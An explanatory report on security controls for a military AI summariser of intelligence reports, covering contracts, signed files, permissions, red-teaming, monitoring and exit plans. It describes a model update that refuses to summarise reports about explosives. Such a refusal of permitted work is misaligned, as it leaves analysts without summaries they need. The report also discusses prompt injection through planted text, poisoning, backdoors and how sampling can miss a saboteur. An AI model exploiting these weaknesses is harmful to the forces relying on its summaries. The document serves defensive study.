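The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommends security controls for each stage of an AI system's life, from contract wording to the destruction of stored data. The guide is advisory, and each part of the department chooses which controls to apply. It does not apply to systems already in operation, although the department wants staff to use it in annual reviews.

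Under the guide, the servers and software that host a model need formal permission to operate, but the model itself does not. The model goes through a cybersecurity assessment, and the results go into the file that the authorising official reads. That official is not responsible for the model's performance. A summariser could therefore pass the assessment while leaving out every fifth casualty report, so the headquarters needs its own officer with the power to reject a model for poor performance.

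More detailed controls are behind schedule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. One of the five uses it plans to cover, a language-model assistant, closely matches this purchase. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

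In early December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still contained only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI rather than language models. Buyers can take ideas from these papers, but there is no finished overlay yet that they can require suppliers to follow.

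### What to settle in the contract

The headquarters has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it asks then for its testers to have access to the model files and training records, and for permission to share their findings with other defence users. The Defense Department encourages such sharing because it avoids repeated tests.

The headquarters can copy contract terms on notice and incident reports from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many US agencies. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a clause that took effect on 19 October for GSA's purchases of language models. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model. After an incident that affects government data, they must report within 72 hours, send daily updates until they resolve it and preserve evidence for 90 days. The clause does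 not cover all defence contracts, but any defence buyer can use the same terms.

The headquarters requires the supplier to deliver the new version's files on the day it gives notice, so that the testers can examine them.

The right to keep a fixed version protects against both bad updates and disputes with the supplier. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to use contract terms that prevent any company from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The headquarters can meet this requirement by holding its own copy of the model and approving every change, but could hardly do so if the model ran on the supplier's servers.

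The contract also has to define what counts as an update. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) raises the question of whether changing a model is ordinary maintenance or a modification outside the original contract. The headquarters avoids that argument by treating each version as a new delivery, which it may test and reject.

These terms must bind the supplier as well as the integrator, since an integrator cannot hand over training records it does not have. The GSA clause holds the contractor responsible even when another company controls the model, so the integrator has a strong reason to get the same promises from the supplier.

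### Traceability, inventories and signed files

Khlaaf and colleagues define traceability as tracking and documenting everything produced during development and manufacturing, and apply it to people as well as data. Workers who rate a model's answers during training could deliberately give bad ones high ratings, and those who prepare the data could plant a backdoor. The headquarters therefore asks which companies supplied these workers and how the supplier checked their work.

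A supplier that collected text from millions of websites cannot identify who wrote every page, but it can record where and when it collected each batch, which filters it used and which datasets went into each version of the model. It can also keep a sealed copy of the data for government investigators to search after an alarm. If the supplier refuses to do even this, the headquarters could still buy the model for summaries that an analyst checks, but should not connect it to anything that acts without review.

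An inventory of the system's components is more achievable. The eight-country supply chain guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, advises buyers to require a software bill of materials and an equivalent list for the AI. For the summariser, these lists would name every software package, model file, adapter and training dataset, with version numbers. If attackers compromise a package, as they did with torchtriton in 2022, security staff can search the list in minutes to see whether the summariser uses it. The lists would not show whether each component is safe.

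The headquarters can detect tampering after release if the supplier signs each file. The supplier runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and signs the string with a secret key. The headquarters recalculates the string from its own copy and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. Changing a single weight would produce a different string, so the check would fail. The tokeniser, chat template and adapters need signatures too, because an attacker can misuse any of them without changing the weights.

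A model poisoned before the supplier signed it will pass this check. The Australian agency also recommends a registry of versions that the user has verified, tested and approved. The headquarters enforces its registry with a second signature, which its testers add after a successful trial. The servers load only files that have both signatures.

### Permissions and an independent attack

The summariser can read only one report at a time and write a summary of it. It cannot send mail, edit a database, run code or carry text from one report into the next, so an instruction planted in a report can spoil only that report's summary.

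These limits prevent the model from connecting a fuel delivery in one report with a troop movement in another. The headquarters could add a second stage that compares fixed items from the summaries, such as places and dates. That stage might reveal something more sensitive than any single report. The Defense Department's guide calls for security and classification staff to plan together for this risk. It also calls for a written agreement on each connection to an outside system, partly so that network defenders do not mistake the AI's activity for an intruder's.

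An independent team then attacks the installed system. Its members must not work for the supplier or the integrator, or report to the officer whose programme depends on the system passing. They receive the model files and several weeks to plant instructions in sample reports, tamper with files, misuse an ordinary account and look for backdoors. The tables in the department's guide list penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) for the development stage but not for deployment. The headquarters should repeat it after installation, because many connections an attacker would use do not exist until then.

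The team will probably find planted text that distorts a summary, since no current model resists every attempt. The headquarters can accept this weakness if the damage stays within one summary and analysts read the original before acting on anything important. It should not accept planted text that changes other summaries or exposes files.

Under the department's process, if engineers cannot fix a serious flaw, the authorising official may either refuse permission or approve the system with a written justification and a plan to deal with the flaw. The headquarters puts an expiry date on every such approval so that the exception does not become permanent.

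### A new version every quarter

Each new version must summarise about 300 fresh test reports without a serious error to support the 1% limit. If an expert takes half an hour to check each summary against its report, one round takes 150 hours. That is almost 19 eight-hour days, so a single checker could barely finish within the 30 days' notice. Four rounds a year take 600 hours, which is substantial but manageable for a system that handles half a million reports.

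In July the supplier delivers a version that writes clearer summaries but refuses to summarise reports that describe how to make explosives. An overall quality score might rise, but the headquarters would lose its summaries of those reports. The testers reject the version, and the April version stays in service while the supplier works on a correction. Meanwhile, engineers keep repairing the surrounding software, which the contract treats as a separate delivery from the model.

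Under the department's guide, adding a model to an approved system usually does not require a new authorisation, although the official can demand one if the risk has changed. This avoids repeating months of paperwork for each version. But a cybersecurity assessor might judge July's version no riskier than April's, so the headquarters cannot rely on that assessment to catch the refusals.

The department's list of controls includes both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software. The headquarters can do both if it stores the last approved version offline, where intruders cannot use it but engineers can restore it within hours.

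Installing only every second update would halve testing to 300 hours a year, but known faults would go unfixed for longer. That could be worthwhile for a summariser that works well. The headquarters also retests the model after compressing it or changing its standing instructions, since either can alter its behaviour without a new version from the supplier.

### Monitoring the model and working without it

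Each working day, analysts choose 50 summaries at random and compare them with the original reports. If the model normally makes a serious error in 0.2% of summaries, the 250 checks each week would find about one error every two weeks. The headquarters sets an alarm to sound when the checks find three or more errors in a week. If the error rate rose to 2%, the alarm would have an 88% chance of sounding in the first week. At the normal rate, there would be a false alarm about once every 16 months. Each check takes six minutes, so the work takes five hours a day, around 5% of the analysts' time.

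Random checks are unlikely to catch a careful saboteur. If planted text alters one of the day's 2,000 summaries, the sample has a 2.5% chance of including it. For reports from outside sources, the headquarters therefore also runs a model from a different supplier, and an analyst reads the original when the two summaries disagree on an important fact. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar comparison of models but warns that the extra complexity and computing may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

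An attacker can target the monitoring itself by flooding a system with junk to make the checks slower and more expensive. The Defense Department lets an official accept the risk of not monitoring a system, but only with a documented reason. Its guide sets no general error thresholds, so each system's owner has to choose them.

When the alarm sounds, the headquarters restores the previous version of the model. If the cause might affect that version too, the analysts work without a model. At five minutes a report, 12 people working eight hours can read about 1,150 of the 2,000 reports, so someone has to decide beforehand which 850 can wait.

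The headquarters rehearses this for one day each quarter and counts how many urgent reports the analysts miss. If they miss any, it changes the reading order or adds staff before relying on the model again. In the department's tables, contingency planning and testing those plans apply to the hosting infrastructure but not to the model. A unit that followed them literally could practise for a server failure but never for a model that runs normally and writes bad summaries.

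### Leaving the supplier

A buyer plans its exit before awarding the contract because a supplier has little reason to help a departing customer. Once a year, the headquarters runs a rival model on its test reports and records how much work switching would take. Keeping its test questions, standing instructions and corrected summaries in ordinary file formats makes switching easier. The GSA clause also requires contractors to support exporting government data in open or standard formats and to avoid restrictions that obstruct switching.

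The clause also requires contractors to delete, when the contract ends, government data and custom versions of the model, including fine-tuned weights, indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The Defense Department's guide extends disposal to test results. Full deletion would protect secrets, but it could destroy evidence that investigators need if a summary later proves to have contributed to a wrongful strike.

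The headquarters therefore orders the supplier to delete its copies and document the deletion, but keeps a sealed archive of its own. The archive holds each version that entered service, the logs and the test results, under the same protection as the intelligence reports. The contract must permit the archive, because the right to use the model may otherwise end with the subscription.

### What each control can and cannot do

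The headquarters' model has no camera, but it summarises reports from systems that do, so sensor deception can still affect its summaries. The ratings in the table are judgements about military AI systems in general, not measurements.

| Control | Poisoning | Software compromise | Sensor deception | Prompt injection | Supplier withdrawal | Unprovoked failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Some | Some | Little | Little | Strong | Some |
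| Traceability and inventories | Some | Strong | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Signed files | Little | Strong | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Minimal permissions | Some | Some | Little | Strong | Little | Some |
| Independent adversarial tests | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Mission tests after each update | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Strong |
| Live monitoring | Little | Some | Some | Some | Little | Strong |
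| Rehearsed manual fallback | Some | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Exit plan | Little | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Little |

No control here is strong against poisoning or sensor deception, so the headquarters has to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause, for instance by requiring a second source before anyone acts on a summary. The "strong" rating for permissions against prompt injection covers harmful actions but not distorted summaries. A manual fallback helps only after someone notices something is wrong.

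### Military-only models

Khlaaf and colleagues doubted in 2024 that controls like these could make a commercial model safe enough. They argued that nobody could guarantee development was free of tampering unless the data and labour behind it were traceable, so states might need to separate military models from commercial ones. They quoted the US Navy's chief information officer, who had said commercial language models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

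They proposed only that governments assess whether anyone could build such models without commercial sources, and whether those models would be more accurate or protect intelligence better. Fine-tuning a commercial model on military data would not achieve separation, because the tuned model would inherit weaknesses from the original.

They gave no estimate of cost, but a rough one is possible. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations needed to train a language model is:

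6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, this gives 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, one training run needs about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $167 million. Staff, data and failed runs would add a great deal to this cost, and the model would need replacing as commercial ones improved. The United States could afford this, but many of its allies probably could not.

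Data is a harder limit than money. If three million people in the Defense Department each wrote 1,000 words every working day for a year, they would produce about a trillion tokens, a twentieth of what this model needs. Most of the rest would probably have to come from the public web, which would bring back the risk of poisoning. A trillion tokens would be enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters, but much of the text would be repetitive or too secret to combine.

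The loss of capability would depend on the task. Summarising foreign-language reports benefits from broad knowledge of languages and places, which a small military dataset would not provide. A classifier that recognises 30 types of vehicle needs much less general knowledge. Khlaaf and colleagues cite evidence that models built for one task can do it better than general ones. An army could also photograph many of the vehicles itself and keep a record of every image.

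Separation would remove a company's power to withdraw a model or restrict its use, and attackers would lose the public copy they can now practise on. But a military language model would still confuse instructions with data and make errors in unfamiliar conditions. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that separation would not cure inaccuracy or stop attackers from extracting data through a model's answers. A secret model would also have fewer users and outside researchers to find its faults.

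The case for separation is therefore good for targeting classifiers and weak for office assistants. The hypothetical headquarters falls between them, and would do better with a commercial model under tight permissions than with a much less capable model of more trustworthy origin, provided analysts read the original reports before anyone uses force.

### Open-weight models run in-house

An open-weight model would give the headquarters some of the same independence at a much lower cost.

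| | Commercial copy on the user's network | Open-weight model in-house | Military-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable training data | As far as the supplier allows | Only if the developer publishes the records | Mostly, if the builder avoids web data |
| Weights available to enemies | Only after a theft | Yes | Only after a theft |
| Effect of a dispute with the developer | Updates and repairs may stop | Future releases may stop | None |
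| Responsibility for repairs | Supplier | Defence user or integrator | Defence user |
| Prompt injection and ordinary errors | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The main security drawback is that an enemy can practise on the same weights, and fine-tuning would probably not stop all the resulting attacks.

Responsibility is also less clear, because a developer that publishes a model may have no contract with the integrator that uses it. A draft of the GSA clause would have passed duties on to open-weight developers. PSC (2026), a trade body for US government contractors, called those duties unworkable. PSC has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem is real, because the headquarters cannot expect a 72-hour incident report from a company that may not know the headquarters is using its model. The headquarters would need to pay an integrator to track security warnings, test replacements and repair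 faults.

For this purchase, an open-weight model makes most sense as the backup. It would let the headquarters keep working after a dispute with its main supplier, and it could provide the second summary of reports from outside sources. There is little public evidence of how well armed forces manage such models.

### Evidence that armed forces follow these practices

Official documents show what armed forces should do more clearly than what they actually do. The department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) still listed the 2025 guide among its publications in July 2026, although the Department of War (2025) had already announced a new five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk. Parts of the guide may therefore need revision.

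Some of the advice has become compulsory for software developers. Since 8 September 2026 they have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For proprietary software, they may use only AI services that were developed to the guide's requirements, have formal approval and let designated authorities audit their use. These rules are the clearest sign that the guide affects practice, but they cover AI that helps to write software, not AI that summarises intelligence.

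In October the department issued standard contract wording that can require suppliers to document their models and safeguards. Suppliers must also answer complaints about a model's output within 15 business days. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that the wording enforces truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It could help the headquarters obtain documents, but it does not set a security standard. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the White House memorandum behind the wording exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the same terms to them.

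The contractor framework in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act would address security more directly. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that Congress wants the framework to extend the department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors. That could bring AI controls into routine compliance checks once the department finishes the framework.

Lee (2026) wrote in *Defence AI* that the British Ministry of Defence's oversight was fragmented, with no single approved framework for models. He works for a security company that could profit from such concerns, and he cites no audit. His account fits the ministry's policy of giving responsibility to many separate organisations, but he does not show that any particular system lacks controls.

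The Army says it corrected the basic faults in its prototype command system within a year of Chiulli's memo, which suggests that a buyer can impose such controls quickly once someone writes the faults down. No public audit appears to show how many military AI systems have a complete inventory, have every new version retested, or have users who rehearse working without the model. The assessments of major AI systems due by January 2028 could supply those figures if Congress or the department publishes them.
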